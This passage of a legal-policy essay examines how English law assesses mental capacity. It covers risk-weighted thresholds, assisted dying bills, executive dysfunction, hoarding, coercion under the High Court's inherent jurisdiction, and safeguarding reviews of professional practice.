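Practitioners have nevertheless continued to read a higher threshold for riskier decisions into the Act. Pritchard-Jones (2016) reviewed two guides, *A Clinician's Brief Guide to the Mental Capacity Act* and one for lawyers. The clinicians' guide said that the threshold depends partly on the consequences of the decision and the harm that would result. The lawyers' guide said that a higher threshold applies to someone who repeatedly makes unwise decisions. Pritchard-Jones thinks both statements conflict with the spirit of the Act and arguably with its provisions. She reads the unwise-decision rule as letting an assessor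 consider the consequences of a decision, but not raise the threshold because of them. The lawyers' version seems especially hard to defend, since each choice that other people disliked would make it harder for the person to keep the right to make the next one.

England's Chief Medical Officer, Professor Sir Chris Whitty, made a similar mistake in January 2025. Hansard records him telling MPs that there was "an absolute expectation within the Act" that more serious decisions need a greater level of capacity. The barrister Alex Ruck Keene objected that the Act sets no stricter requirement for decisions about life and death. Whitty then retracted the claim, according to *Chris Whitty admits error in assisted dying evidence to MPs* in Today's Wills and Probate.

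Some authority supports a higher threshold. The Court of Appeal decided *Re T*, and British judges have often referred to Donaldson's idea since. In *Concepts of mental capacity for patients requesting assisted suicide* (2014), the psychiatrists and palliative care researchers Price, McCormack and colleagues still described it as established in English law, nine years after Parliament passed the Act.

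Donaldson's remark can be read as a point about information, which does not require a sliding scale. A patient making a grave decision usually has more serious consequences to understand, and he fails the functional test if he cannot understand them. An assessor who also expects him to reason better than other people because he might die is adding a requirement that Parliament left out. On this reading, C had to understand his poor chance of surviving gangrene when he refused the amputation, but that poor chance did not raise the standard of understanding he had to meet.

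### The cost of each mistake

Drane defended the sliding scale by pointing out that an assessor can err by overriding a patient who has capacity or by deferring to one who lacks it. To compare these errors, let *q* be the probability that a patient lacks capacity, *o* the harm of overriding him if he has it, and *d* the harm of deferring to him if he does not.

If the assessor overrides the patient, she is mistaken only if he has capacity, which has a probability of 1 − *q*. Her expected cost is therefore (1 − *q*) × *o*. If she defers to him, she is mistaken only if he lacks capacity, and her expected cost is *q* × *d*. Overriding costs less when

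(1 − *q*) × *o* < *q* × *d*, which is the same as *q* > *o* / (*o* + *d*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. The last column of the table applies it to a patient with a 30% chance of lacking capacity.

| Costs of the two mistakes | Override if the probability of incapacity exceeds | Patient with a 30% chance of lacking capacity |
|---|---:|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | Defer |
| Overriding a capable person is three times as bad | 0.75 | Defer |
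| Deferring to an incapable person is nine times as bad | 0.1 | Override |

The balance of probabilities, which the Act uses for every decision, corresponds to the first row. In effect, Parliament treated the two mistakes as equally bad whatever the patient was deciding.

Drane's argument works only if the harm of wrongly deferring to someone grows faster with risk than the harm of wrongly overriding them, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two. This may be so when a hospital asks a confused man to stay one more night, since staying would do him little harm and leaving might kill him. It is much less clear for JB, the woman with gangrene. If she had lacked capacity, deferring to her might have led to her death. But overriding her when she had capacity would have meant sedating her and cutting off part of her leg against her will. If both harms are a hundred times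 greater than in a minor decision, the threshold is the same for both decisions.

A careful assessment does become more valuable as the stakes rise, however. Suppose the two mistakes each do 1 unit of harm and a patient has a 20% chance of lacking capacity. The assessor should defer to him, with an expected harm of 0.2. A perfect assessment would remove that harm, so it is worth 0.2. If each mistake does 100 units of harm, she should still defer, but a perfect assessment is now worth 20. So even someone who thinks the threshold should never move has a reason to spend 90 minutes with a patient who might die.

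Doctors treat acceptance and refusal differently because wrongly deferring to a patient can do more harm when he refuses treatment. If a man with an infection accepts antibiotics, deferring to him does no harm even if he lacks capacity, because anyone deciding in his best interests would choose them too. If he refuses, deferring to him could be disastrous. The probability that he lacks capacity may be much the same in both cases. A doctor can therefore have good reason to investigate his capacity only if he refuses, but this doesn't justify recording that he has the capacity to accept antibiotics and lacks the capacity to refuse them.

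The model sets a threshold for how sure the assessor must be, and it assumes she already knows what level of ability counts as capacity. It therefore does not support the claim that more serious decisions require greater ability.

The model also assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong done to a capable person. But many people think that surgeons who operate on a capable woman against her will wrong her even if they save her life, and that the good they might do to other patients does not make this acceptable. Setting *o* extremely high does not capture this view well, because the threshold would then be close to 1. Since some doubt nearly always remains, doctors could protect almost no one.

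The model also assumes that overriding someone who lacks capacity does no harm. Mr B, who lacked capacity and refused an amputation, would have suffered from being forced to have one. Suppose that force does 2 units of harm whoever the patient is, that overriding a capable person does 1 unit more, and that deferring to an incapable one does 9. The threshold then rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The model also counts no harm from deferring to a capable patient who dies as a result. That fits the right to make unwise decisions, but the patient's family may count the death as a harm.

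The assessor's bias is probably a bigger problem. She has to estimate both the chance that the patient lacks capacity and the harm that each possible mistake would do. A doctor who is appalled by a refusal may exaggerate that chance and the harm of letting the patient refuse. Suppose the true chance is 5% and she estimates 15%. With a threshold of 50% her error makes no difference, but with a threshold of 10% she overrides a patient who is 95% likely to have capacity. The fixed threshold in the Act is crude, but it gives a doctor's alarm less influence over the decision.

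### Presuming or showing the capacity to end one's life

Ms B could require her doctors to stop ventilating her. A terminally ill woman in England and Wales cannot require a doctor to supply a lethal drug, and helping someone to end their life is a crime there. People on both sides of the debate about changing the law agree that she should need capacity, but they disagree about whether doctors should presume she has it or somebody should have to show it.

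Lord Falconer chaired the Commission on Assisted Dying, and two supporters of assisted dying funded it. It began taking evidence in 2010 and recommended legalisation in 2012. Price and colleagues analysed 36 transcripts of oral evidence and 12 written submissions. Everyone who discussed capacity thought it an important safeguard, but few said what they meant by it. Of the ten submissions that did, five described a narrow, intellectual ability, and five included emotion, motives or values. One expert thought depression was highly likely to influence a person's decision. Another warned that most depressed patients would pass the Act's test.

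The experts were no clearer about the presumption. Of the 33 oral submissions that touched on capacity, 5 clearly said that assessors should presume it and 2 that they should not. Another 7 were unclear or contradictory, and 19 did not discuss the presumption. Nine recommended using the Mental Capacity Act, but only two of these also clearly accepted its presumption. The Commission may have caused some of the confusion, because its members asked directly about capacity in only seven sessions and few witnesses specialised in mental health. Price and Hotopf, who had advised the Commission to be cautious, left out their own evidence.

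Price and colleagues concluded that the experts were drifting towards a presumption of incapacity. They saw a difficulty with this because the Act defines a lack of capacity but does not specify how much capacity would be enough if a person had to prove that she had it.

Parliament has since considered two versions of the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill and passed neither. The Commons approved the first, Kim Leadbeater's, in June 2025, but it ran out of time in the Lords in 2026 after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, reintroduced it on 17 June 2026 (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). MPs voted it down on 11 September by 286 to 270. An MP could bring a similar Bill next year but would have to start the process from scratch, according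 to Hits Radio's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*.

Clause 3 of the UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, as it left the Commons in 2025, defined capacity as the 2005 Act does. The Bill covered adults whose doctors reasonably expected them to die within six months. Two doctors had to assess each patient separately, and either doctor had to refer the patient to a psychiatrist or another doctor with relevant experience if they doubted the patient's capacity. A panel then had to be "satisfied" that the patient had capacity, as did the coordinating doctor when the patient confirmed the request after a further period for reflection. The government's *Letter to Earl Howe* (2026) explains that the Bill also provided for an assessment of capacity when assistance was given.

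With these checks, nobody could have used the presumption as a reason not to assess her capacity. The checks do not settle what happens if the doctors remain unsure after assessing it. In a briefing for peers, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman (2025) argue that if doubt remained, the 2005 Act's presumption would require the panel to find that she had the capacity to end her life. They add that the Act's principles belong to a system in which someone else can decide in a person's best interests if she cannot, but nobody could choose an assisted death for her on that basis.

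The 2005 Act's support principle causes a further difficulty. *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) explains that professionals would have had a legal duty to help people have the capacity to decide to end their own lives. That help could enable a woman with a learning disability to make a choice that the Bill offered to everyone else, but it might also unintentionally become help to choose death. An earlier presentation, *Capacity decisions to end ones own life* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2025), doubts that either the presumption of capacity or this duty is compatible with the state's obligations to protect life under the European Court of Human Rights case *Haas*.

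MPs debated two alternatives in February 2025. Daniel Francis, a Labour MP whose daughter has a learning disability, proposed that assessors assume a person lacks capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. His amendment would also have removed the support principle. He accepted that a presumption of capacity is right in daily life, where people should not have to prove their capacity for every decision, but thought it dangerous when the evidence was limited and the person would die. A second amendment would have required proof of capacity beyond reasonable doubt and removed the unwise-decision rule as well. Opher replied that doctors use the existing test every day, and that a special version would confuse them and make patients less safe. Another MP, Sarah Olney, answered that nobody was proposing to change the test for other decisions. The version that went to the Lords included neither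 amendment.

Both amendments would have changed who loses when there is doubt, and the second would also have changed how much doubt is acceptable, but neither would have required greater ability. Francis's reversal of the presumption would probably have affected fewer people than either side thought. If the balance of probabilities still applied, the reversal would have changed the result only when the evidence was missing or evenly balanced.

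Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would change much more. If that means being 95% sure, the cost model implies that wrongly helping someone to die is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing to help. Opponents of assisted dying may think 19 is too low, because a person wrongly helped dies without having really decided to. But the Bill applied to people with about six months to live, so a wrong refusal could leave a capable woman to spend most of her remaining life in a condition she had chosen to escape. Refusing her request would not force anything on her body, though, whereas overriding Ms B's refusal of treatment would have. That is a reason to demand more proof for an assisted death than for a refusal of treatment, but it does not justify a figure of 19. Removing the unwise-decision rule would make matters worse, since an assessor who thinks choosing death is always unwise could then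 turn everyone down.

Owen and colleagues propose a promising compromise in their briefing. They would keep a functional test modelled on the Act's, list the information a person needs to understand, and require the assessors and the panel to be satisfied that she has capacity rather than presume it. They based the opening words on a Hong Kong law about advance refusals of life-sustaining treatment. Similar safeguards exist elsewhere. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, finds that a positive assessment of capacity is the central precondition wherever assisted dying is legal.

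How well any of these rules would work depends on the assessors. Gareth Owen, a psychiatrist and the first author of the briefing, told MPs that capacity assessments are fairly reliable in current practice, but that nobody should expect the same for a decision as novel and profound as ending one's life (Hansard). Assessors' views about assisted dying may also bias them. In a survey of American forensic psychiatrists cited by Price and colleagues, those with ethical objections recommended a higher threshold and a more extensive review. CLADD (2023), a research group that includes Owen, warned a parliamentary committee that the opposite bias is also possible, because an assessor who considers asking to die a reasonable response to suffering may check the person's capacity only lightly.

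## Impairment and pressure that an interview can miss

A capacity assessment is mostly a conversation, so spending longer on it helps only if the problem shows up in conversation. Impairment from some brain injuries may not. A man with such an injury and diabetes may explain that he needs insulin twice a day and could die without it, then go home and not take it. Coercion can be just as hard to detect. A woman whose family has threatened to kill her may say calmly that she is going back to them because she wants to.

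### The frontal lobe paradox

The frontal lobes support executive functions, which are the abilities to plan, start and stop actions, and keep a goal in mind. An injury can damage these abilities but leave speech, memory and measured intelligence largely intact, so that someone can describe exactly what they ought to do and then not do it. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Ryan-Morgan, 2020) credits Walsh with first describing it in 1985. Neuropsychologists at the British Psychological Society report seeing it after strokes, infections and blows to the head, and in people with some dementias or long-standing, poorly controlled diabetes.

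An interviewer unintentionally provides much of what such a patient lacks. She chooses the subject, asks about the insulin at the right moment and brings him back when he digresses, which nobody does for him at home. According to The Conversation's *Frontal lobe paradox*, a trip to the shops can reveal difficulties that standard tests of memory and attention miss, because he has to remember why he went and cope when the shop has run out of bread. The article describes a woman who persuaded several professionals that she could safely live alone after a serious brain injury. She could not make meals or remember the medication that kept her alive, and she died at home soon afterwards.

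The research on the paradox is thin. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox. A Scoping Review* (2022) found few studies specifically about it, and some articles relied on other people's position papers as evidence for it. It was also unclear which disorders the term covered. These gaps are no reason to dismiss what clinicians have seen, but an assessor has to find out whether a particular patient talks better than they cope, rather than assume it of everyone with a frontal injury.

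### Unable or unwilling

Many people with healthy brains describe a risk accurately and then ignore it, so a gap between someone's words and actions does not show that they lack capacity. The Act requires an *inability* to use or weigh information, not mere unwillingness.

The Act is also about making decisions, not carrying them out. If a woman decides to take her tablets at eight and forgets, she may need an alarm, but forgetting does not show that she cannot decide. Executive dysfunction affects her capacity only if it stops her from using the information when she makes the decision. Deciding and carrying out are hard to separate when the decision is to live alone, because it commits her to hundreds of smaller decisions she must make unprompted. When she turns down a carer, the relevant information includes what is likely to happen at home without one. If she cannot take into account that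 she keeps leaving the gas on, she may be unable to make that decision, even if she can recite gas safety rules.

Evidence from daily life can help to separate inability from unwillingness, especially if it shows how the person behaves under different conditions. Suppose the man with diabetes takes 8 of 20 insulin doses when left alone and 19 of 20 when a carer telephones (both figures are invented). If he disliked insulin, he would probably ignore many of the calls, so the pattern suggests that he wants the insulin but has trouble getting started. If he took 8 doses either way, he might well be choosing to miss the rest. Neither pattern is conclusive. He might, for example, take the insulin only to stop the carer from ringing. The calls are also a form of help that the support principle requires others to try before concluding that he lacks capacity.

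The assessor should show him the record as well. Under Theis's ruling in CT's case, he does not have to accept that he has a brain injury, but she can ask him about the missed doses. He may say that the injections hurt and he would rather take his chances. If he insists that he never missed a dose, although the unused insulin is still in the fridge, he is mistaken about a fact she can check.

An assessor can get evidence from carers, relatives and medical records, or by watching the person cook. Each has drawbacks. For example, an exhausted daughter may remember only the bad weeks, and an observer in the kitchen may prompt the person just by being there.

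### Darlington v AW

Some people can usually make a decision but lose the ability in particular circumstances. In *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors* (2025), Ms Justice Henke had to decide whether this was true of AW, an autistic woman of 18 with complex post-traumatic stress disorder and disordered eating. AW had repeatedly harmed herself, taken overdoses and gone onto railway lines. Courts had authorised her carers to lock the doors and windows, keep two staff with her and restrain her if she tried to leave.

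Assessors had disagreed about her for a year. In May 2024 one found she had capacity to decide about her home and care. In June an NHS psychologist found she lacked it even when she was settled, and in July a court-appointed expert thought it fluctuated. Six days after the Court of Protection first authorised her confinement, an assessor found she had capacity to sign her tenancy agreement.

Dr Ince, the psychiatrist whose evidence mattered most, interviewed AW three times at her placement and found that she spoke eloquently and at length. He thought that she could understand and retain information about her care, but that particular triggers, such as a rupture in a relationship or a perceived threat to her autonomy, stopped her from using or weighing it. He attributed this to executive dysfunction arising from trauma and her neurodevelopmental conditions. He could learn little about these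 lapses by interviewing her when she was calm and cooperative.

Courts sometimes take a long view of fluctuating capacity and treat the person as lacking capacity throughout. Sir Mark Hedley did this in a 2019 case, reasoning that managing one's affairs makes continuous and unpredictable demands. But this approach also takes away decisions the person could have made when well. Courts can instead make an anticipatory declaration, a ruling in advance that carers may lawfully act if the person later loses capacity. Cobb made one in 2019 for a man who had "meltdowns", and Theis made one in 2024 for a man whose carers could clearly see when he was becoming too distressed to decide.

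Ince at first thought a declaration could work for AW if her carers had clear, objective criteria. By the end of his oral evidence, every party agreed that nobody could specify clearly enough when she would lack capacity or what carers should then do. Henke found that AW had capacity in all the disputed areas and refused to make a declaration, saying she had to guard against paternalism and against treating unwise decisions as incapable ones. In a crisis, carers could rely on the ordinary protection that sections 5 and 6 of the Act give to someone who reasonably believes that a person lacks capacity.

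This seems right on the evidence. A declaration would have allowed staff to act when AW lost capacity without telling them how to recognise that she had, so they would still have had to assess her on the spot. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025), by a team of barristers and academics, explains "reasonable belief" as meaning "we do not expect perfection, but a coherent explanation". The team hopes that staff will work with AW while she is well to write down what she would want in another crisis. But section 6 covers only restraint, not deprivation of liberty, so carers may be able to rely on it to pull her back from a railway line, but not to keep her locked in afterwards. If threats to her autonomy triggered her lapses in capacity, locking her in may have caused some of them.

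AW's refusal of food shows how hard it can be to tell when a lapse in capacity begins. In April 2025, after she had eaten nothing for nine days, a hospital found that she lacked capacity to decide about a feeding tube. It did not insert one because the force required might have done more harm than good. Ince later said that AW's decisions not to eat were authentic and drew on her own experience, but that starvation had probably impaired her ability to use information. A person may therefore have capacity when they first refuse food and lose that capacity as a result of not eating.

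### Hoarding

Hoarding can produce a similar gap between what someone says and does, but over years instead of minutes. *Hoarding behaviour and social care support* (Caerwynt and Deerfield, 2026) defines it as accumulating so many possessions that they threaten a person's safety, while being unable to throw them away. Hoarding is a diagnosable condition, so disputes about capacity are mostly about the functional test. The paper also reports that clinicians diagnose it most often in people on lower incomes. Perhaps this is partly because wealthier people can fill several rooms of a large home without anyone calling the council.

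*Nottingham City Council v CD*, which the Court of Protection published in November 2026, adds to what Mental Capacity Law and Policy calls a small stock of published judgments on capacity and hoarding. *Items and belongings* (Martineau, 2022) summarises an earlier one, *AC and GC*, which set out what a person needs to understand about their belongings. That includes whether the rooms are still usable, whether people can move around safely, whether there is a danger of fire or vermin, and whether the building itself is at risk. An assessor can check all of this by walking through the house. But the judge also included the point that removing hazardous quantities of belongings is possible and desirable on a "normal" evaluation of their usefulness. That comes close to requiring the person to share other people's view of how useful their belongings are, which is hard to reconcile with the unwise-decision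 rule.

A fairer test would be whether the person can use what they know when they have an object in their hand. For example, a man might say he wants a clear path to the front door, and a support worker might offer to help him sort one box. If he picks up each newspaper, agrees that it is blocking the way and puts it back, week after week, that is some evidence that he cannot act on his own aim. But if he says that he understands the danger and would rather keep the newspapers, he may simply disagree with her.

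People found to lack capacity can lose their homes. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Hoarding* (2025) describes a case in which a judge at first allowed the council only to "encourage" a man to leave his home. He refused, and on 14 October 2025 the court authorised the council to remove him using restraint. He left six days later without being restrained, but the council had found nowhere suitable for him to live.

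### Pressure from another person

Undue influence is pressure from another person that stops a decision from being the decider's own. A frightened person may be no more able to choose freely than AW in a crisis. But the Act does not cover a healthy adult whose husband has terrified her into obedience, because she has no impairment of the mind or brain.

When impairment and pressure combine, the Act can still apply. *Re W* (2025), which 39 Essex Chambers also discuss, concerned a 32-year-old woman with a learning disability who had been forced to marry. An expert thought she could make decisions about sex in a safe and respectful relationship, but would probably give in to even slight coercion. She was eager to please, and her disability made this harder to resist. The judge found that she lacked capacity to decide whom she saw. Because the council could therefore keep most dangerous people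 away from her, the judge found that she had capacity to decide about sex and marriage. The result is awkward because the court protected one freedom by restricting another, which it could not have done under the Act if she had been just as eager to please but had no disability.

For adults outside the Act, the High Court can use its *inherent jurisdiction*, a power that judges developed without a statute. In *Re SA* (2005), Mr Justice Munby used it to protect a young deaf woman from a marriage she might not have understood or freely agreed to. He described a vulnerable adult as someone who may have no mental disorder but is under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to make a free choice.

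The leading case is *DL v A Local Authority* (Court of Appeal, 2012). DL lived with his elderly parents in a house that his father owned. The council alleged that he had assaulted and threatened them, controlled who visited, and pressed his father to sign over the house and his mother to move into a care home. DL argued that the 2005 Act dealt comprehensively with adults' decision-making and left no room for the High Court's older power to protect vulnerable adults. New Law Journal's *High Court—Inherent Jurisdiction—Vulnerable adults* (2012) reports that the Court of Appeal held that the High Court could still use this power in cases to which the Act did not apply. The court reasoned that the Act had filled a gap for people who lacked capacity, and that nothing in it suggested Parliament meant to leave people like DL's parents without protection.

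DL's argument had some merit, because Parliament had chosen a test with definite conditions, and a broad judicial power beside it could let courts do what the test forbids. The Court of Appeal answered that judges should use the power to free someone's decision-making, not to make better decisions for them. An order requiring DL to stop threatening his parents, for example, would leave them free to go on living with him.

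### The flight on 22 October

In October 2026, police used this power to stop a woman from boarding a plane. X, in her late twenties, had lived in Europe with her husband and their young son. *Autonomy “squashed by coercion”*, a case note by Oliver Lewis in Coercive control and the law, reports her allegations, which no court has tested, that her husband strangled and raped her. She fled to England in September, asked about a divorce and claimed asylum. Police then learned that her husband had allegedly tracked her devices and passed her address to her family, and threats to kill her followed. She rated her risk of serious injury at ten out of ten. Officers took samples of her DNA so that they could identify her body if she were killed.

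After renewed contact with her husband, X changed her mind. She told the police that she was travelling to her family in the Middle East voluntarily and trusted them to protect her. She also said, "I have to go." Hours before her flight on 22 October, Mr Justice Hayden made an urgent order by telephone forbidding her to leave the country.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Protecting autonomy* (2026) quotes Hayden's judgment at length. The police accepted that X could understand, retain and communicate the relevant information. They did not mention whether she could use or weigh it, which is the ability fear would affect, but nobody claimed that she had an impairment. The police asked only for a short order to give her "some breathing space". Hayden found the change in her account striking, particularly because she had never withdrawn what she had said about the abuse. By the next hearing,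 a week later, she was working with the police and accepted that the journey would probably have ended in her death. He took this as a sign that she had begun to recover her autonomy.

Her later agreement is encouraging, but it cannot justify the order, because the judge did not have it when he made his decision. It is also weak evidence, since a person who is under pressure from her family may yield to pressure from the police as well. The case for the order is based on what was known beforehand, namely her earlier detailed and consistent account, the reported threats, and her reversal after contact with the man she had fled. None of this depends on thinking her choice to travel was bad.

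### How far the power reaches

Longer and more restrictive orders are harder to defend. In *Southend-on-Sea v Meyers* (2019), a 97-year-old man who had capacity wanted to go on living with his son in a squalid bungalow. Hayden temporarily barred him from living with his son. The order took away what the man had chosen, though it did not simply override him for his own good, because the son's behaviour was part of the danger. Judges have also disagreed about whether the power allows them to deprive a capable adult of liberty.

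The limits of the power also depend on whether someone must be exerting pressure. Lexis+'s practice note *Protecting Capacitous but Vulnerable Adults via the High Court’s Inherent Jurisdiction* describes the power as protecting people at risk from the actions or inactions of others. But Christine Cooper, who represented a council before Cobb, reports an application about a man whom nobody was said to be oppressing. The council relied on his physical and mental illness and chronic alcohol abuse, although the last assessment had found that he could make his own decisions. Munby's phrase "some other reason" might cover him. If it does, it might also cover almost anyone whose habits are dangerous enough, and councils could use the High Court to get around the Act.

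In *X and Y* (2026), the Supreme Court held that judges could not use the inherent jurisdiction to set aside a valid adoption order, but it did not take up the argument that the jurisdiction gives them no power at all to make substantive orders about children. 39 Essex Chambers infers from this in its *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) that whether the jurisdiction exists is no longer the main question for vulnerable adults either.

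### When every answer counts against the person

A suspicion of executive dysfunction or coercion can become impossible to disprove, whatever the person says. If a man with a brain injury explains the risks badly, a professional can conclude that he does not understand them, but can also dismiss a good explanation as the frontal lobe paradox. Similarly, a professional can treat a woman as a victim whether she says that her husband controls her or denies it, by assuming that he told her to deny it. Professionals who dislike a choice could reason this way in good faith. The unwise-decision rule would not stop them, because they would no longer need to call the choice unwise.

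The remedy is to require evidence that could have disproved the assessor's theory. An assessor who suspects executive dysfunction can write down in advance what she expects, for instance that the patient will miss most meals if nobody prompts him, and then have someone check. If he eats without prompting, she should give up the theory or at least trust it less. She needs several instances of failure, because everyone makes occasional mistakes, and should compare them with what he says he wants, not with what she wants for him. She also needs evidence that the impairment causes the failures. If he lived on biscuits and ignored his post for thirty years before his accident, the accident probably did not cause those habits.

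The best evidence of coercion is the suspected coercer's conduct, such as sending threatening messages, intercepting the person's post or emptying their bank account. Professionals should see the person alone and more than once, with an independent interpreter if needed. A sudden change of mind is relevant, but people do go back to difficult marriages for their own reasons, including love and children. A woman's choice to stay with her husband does not by itself show that he controls her.

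Even with good evidence, it matters how long an order lasts while the court decides whether the person has capacity. AW spent about a year under court-authorised confinement before Henke concluded that the evidence did not rebut the presumption. In *Nottinghamshire County Council v JW & Anor*, Rogers (2026) found that a 57-year-old married woman had capacity in all material areas. He regretted having to give the fourth full judgment about her, fifteen months after the first. By contrast, X was back before the judge within a week, with a lawyer.

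Because X decided to stay, her case leaves open what the court should have done if she had spent some weeks somewhere safe, out of her husband's reach, and still wanted to fly home. The reasoning in DL suggests that the court should have let her go, and Hayden said that she was free to make good or bad decisions. But he also said that respecting her "overborne" choice would have meant abandoning her to a grave risk to her life. A judge who expected her to be killed would find it very hard to accept that the choice was now her own.

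## How professionals apply the rules

Unlike X, who had a High Court judge and, within a week, a lawyer, most people whose capacity is in doubt have only a nurse or a social worker, who also has other cases. Researchers describe two opposite mistakes by these professionals. Some presume capacity without checking and leave the person in danger. Others decide that a person lacks capacity because of a diagnosis or a disagreement, without applying the functional test.

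### Presuming capacity and walking away

Local safeguarding adults boards in England must arrange a review when an adult dies of known or suspected abuse or neglect and agencies might have worked better to protect them. They must also review some cases in which the adult survived. London's boards completed 27 of these reviews between April 2015 and April 2017, according to *Learning from Safeguarding Adult Reviews on Self-Neglect*. Community Care, a magazine for social workers, reported that 21 of the 27 mentioned mental capacity, which produced lessons more often than any other area of practice. Reviewers described missing or poor assessments and too little respectful challenge of people's decisions. A mention of capacity doesn't necessarily indicate a failure, but only one case drew any praise for how staff had dealt with it. The analysts who compared the reviews saw "fundamental flaws"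 in how professionals understood and applied the Mental Capacity Act.

*Second national analysis of safeguarding adult reviews*, by Preston-Shoot, Braye and colleagues, is the latest such analysis. It covers 652 reviews that English safeguarding boards completed between April 2019 and March 2023, and examines 229 of them in depth. Reviewers criticised the attention staff had paid to mental capacity in 58% of the 229 and praised it in 11%. They criticised only risk assessment more often.

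Many of the criticisms concerned the presumption. Some professionals assumed capacity because the person spoke well, even though they knew the person had psychosis or dementia, which gave them reason to check. Others relied on an old assessment, or reasoned that someone who could make simple daily decisions could also make a much harder one. They described self-neglect, drug use, sex work and heavy drinking as "lifestyle choices". In three of four cases one reviewer examined, staff had recorded a doubt about the person's capacity after an apparently unwise decision, but there was no evidence that anyone had assessed it. These cases are the hardest to excuse because the staff's own doubt should have led them to inquire, as the Court of Appeal has since required of councils in TDB.

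According to Preston-Shoot and colleagues, one reviewer blamed an "erroneous belief" that the unwise-decision rule amounts to a right to make unwise decisions. Adults with capacity do have that right, but the staff relied on it before finding out whether the person had capacity.

Services also sometimes "walked away" after an assessor found that someone had capacity, though the Act does not require this. If a man with capacity refuses to leave a freezing flat, nobody can make him go, but a social worker can still offer to get his boiler repaired and come back next week.

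These reviews cannot show how common such mistakes are. Boards choose cases in which something went badly wrong, and 82% of the people in the 652 reviews had died, according to the Local Government Association's executive summary of the analysis. Councils made 185,270 enquiries into possible abuse or neglect in 2024–25, according to Mental Capacity Report's *The Wider Context* (2025). Boards had been completing about 163 reviews a year, or roughly one for every thousand enquiries. The 58% also does not describe all 652 reviews. Preston-Shoot and colleagues deliberately included every review that involved one of the rarer kinds of abuse, such as sexual exploitation, or a person from one of several ethnic minorities. Boards also withheld 23 reviews because they were too sensitive, and Preston-Shoot and colleagues report that eight boards appear to have completed none in four years.

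The reviews also cannot show that poor attention to capacity caused the deaths. Researchers would need to compare them with the files of similar people who came to no harm. If 58% of those files had the same fault, it would be hard to blame the fault for the difference in outcome. Reviewers also know the outcome, which makes a missed assessment look more important than it may have seemed at the time. The reviews do, however, describe in detail how staff reason when they make mistakes.

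### Assuming that someone lacks capacity

Professionals in the same reviews also made the opposite mistake. One agency recorded that a person "was deemed to not have capacity" and that a full test was unnecessary because the person had gone to hospital. In other cases, professionals let parents decide for their adult children without assessing whether the children could decide for themselves. Doctors authorised staff to give medication covertly, and nobody recorded a capacity assessment or a best-interests decision.

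When one man objected to living in a care home, his mental health team sought authorisation to deprive him of his liberty there, although nobody had found that he lacked the capacity to decide where to live. The team may have had good reasons to doubt his capacity, but it could not treat his objection as a substitute for an assessment.

In 2014, a House of Lords select committee reviewed how the Act was working. *A Delphi survey of practitioner's understanding of mental capacity* (Clerk, Schaub and colleagues, 2018) summarises its findings. The committee thought a culture of paternalism and risk-aversion had kept the Act from becoming part of ordinary practice. It also found that awareness and understanding of the Act were poor, and that professionals felt a tension between letting people decide and their duty to keep them safe. The committee had heard from many interested groups, including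 adults with learning disabilities and organisations for people with dementia. Such evidence is good for identifying problems but can't show how common they are, because people with a bad experience have more reason to come forward.

Clerk and colleagues used short scenarios to find out what staff would do. They recruited 98 practitioners, mostly nurses and care assistants, through managers and colleagues. In one scenario, a woman with a learning disability was in hospital with chest injuries and kept interfering with her treatment. About 22% of the practitioners thought staff should sedate her even if she had the capacity to refuse, which would be unlawful.

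Another scenario concerned a man with a history of anxiety and paranoia who refused a life-saving transfusion because he "did not want anyone's blood". Of the respondents, 63% said staff could assess his capacity and 56% said they should respect his decision, so at least 19% said both. The two answers are compatible if staff respect the refusal only after establishing that he has capacity. But 27%, mostly care assistants, said a religious reason for refusing would make a difference. Such a reason might suggest that paranoia was not behind the refusal, but if he had capacity, he could refuse for any reason or none.

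The practitioners also disagreed about what to do for an older man who was spending his money unwisely, although they all worked under the same Act and had read the same few sentences about him. About 14% would have done nothing, 14% would have raised a safeguarding alert and 17% wanted a best-interests assessment, which makes sense only if he lacks capacity. The sample was not representative, and people may behave differently with a real patient, whom they can question.

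### What professionals say about the presumption

People who assess capacity generally think they do it well. *Experiences of assessing mental capacity in England and Wales* (Ariyo, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 611 professionals between February 2019 and January 2020. Half were social workers, and just over half of the sample made more than 25 assessments a year. On average, they rated how well they assessed capacity at 3.9 out of 5. Doctors other than psychiatrists were the least confident, at about 3.5.

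This is hard to reconcile with the poor understanding that the House of Lords committee described five years earlier. Practice may have improved, but Ariyo and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, social media and two academic conferences, so people with an interest in capacity were probably more likely to answer. Respondents who made more assessments also felt more competent, perhaps because experience had taught them something or only because it had made the task familiar. The survey did not measure whether their assessments were right.

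Some of the same researchers then interviewed 44 professionals for *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world* (McWilliams, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024): 8 social workers, 8 clinical psychologists, 8 psychiatrists, 7 other doctors, 7 lawyers and 6 other health professionals. They set a quota for each of the five main professions and recruited between April and September 2021, starting with survey respondents who were willing to take part in more research. When they ran short of lawyers and non-psychiatric doctors, they asked interviewees to suggest others. The interviews lasted 20 to 60 minutes and covered seven questions, including what the person understood by the presumption of capacity. The researchers sorted the answers to each question into three themes.

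Most interviewees approved of the presumption. Some said it reminded them to treat each decision separately. A social worker explained that a person might be able to sign a power of attorney but not choose what to eat, or the other way round. A lawyer was less comfortable presuming that someone could sell a house and give the money away than presuming that they could take £20 to the shops.

Other interviewees found the presumption awkward because they assess people only when somebody already suspects a lack of capacity. They found it hard to put the suspicion aside, though the law does not require them to.

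Some made the more serious complaint that professionals used the presumption to avoid the work and cost of an assessment, and responsibility for managing a person who might turn out to lack capacity. One social worker thought that presuming capacity too readily was "as great a sin as invading the person's right to make a decision".

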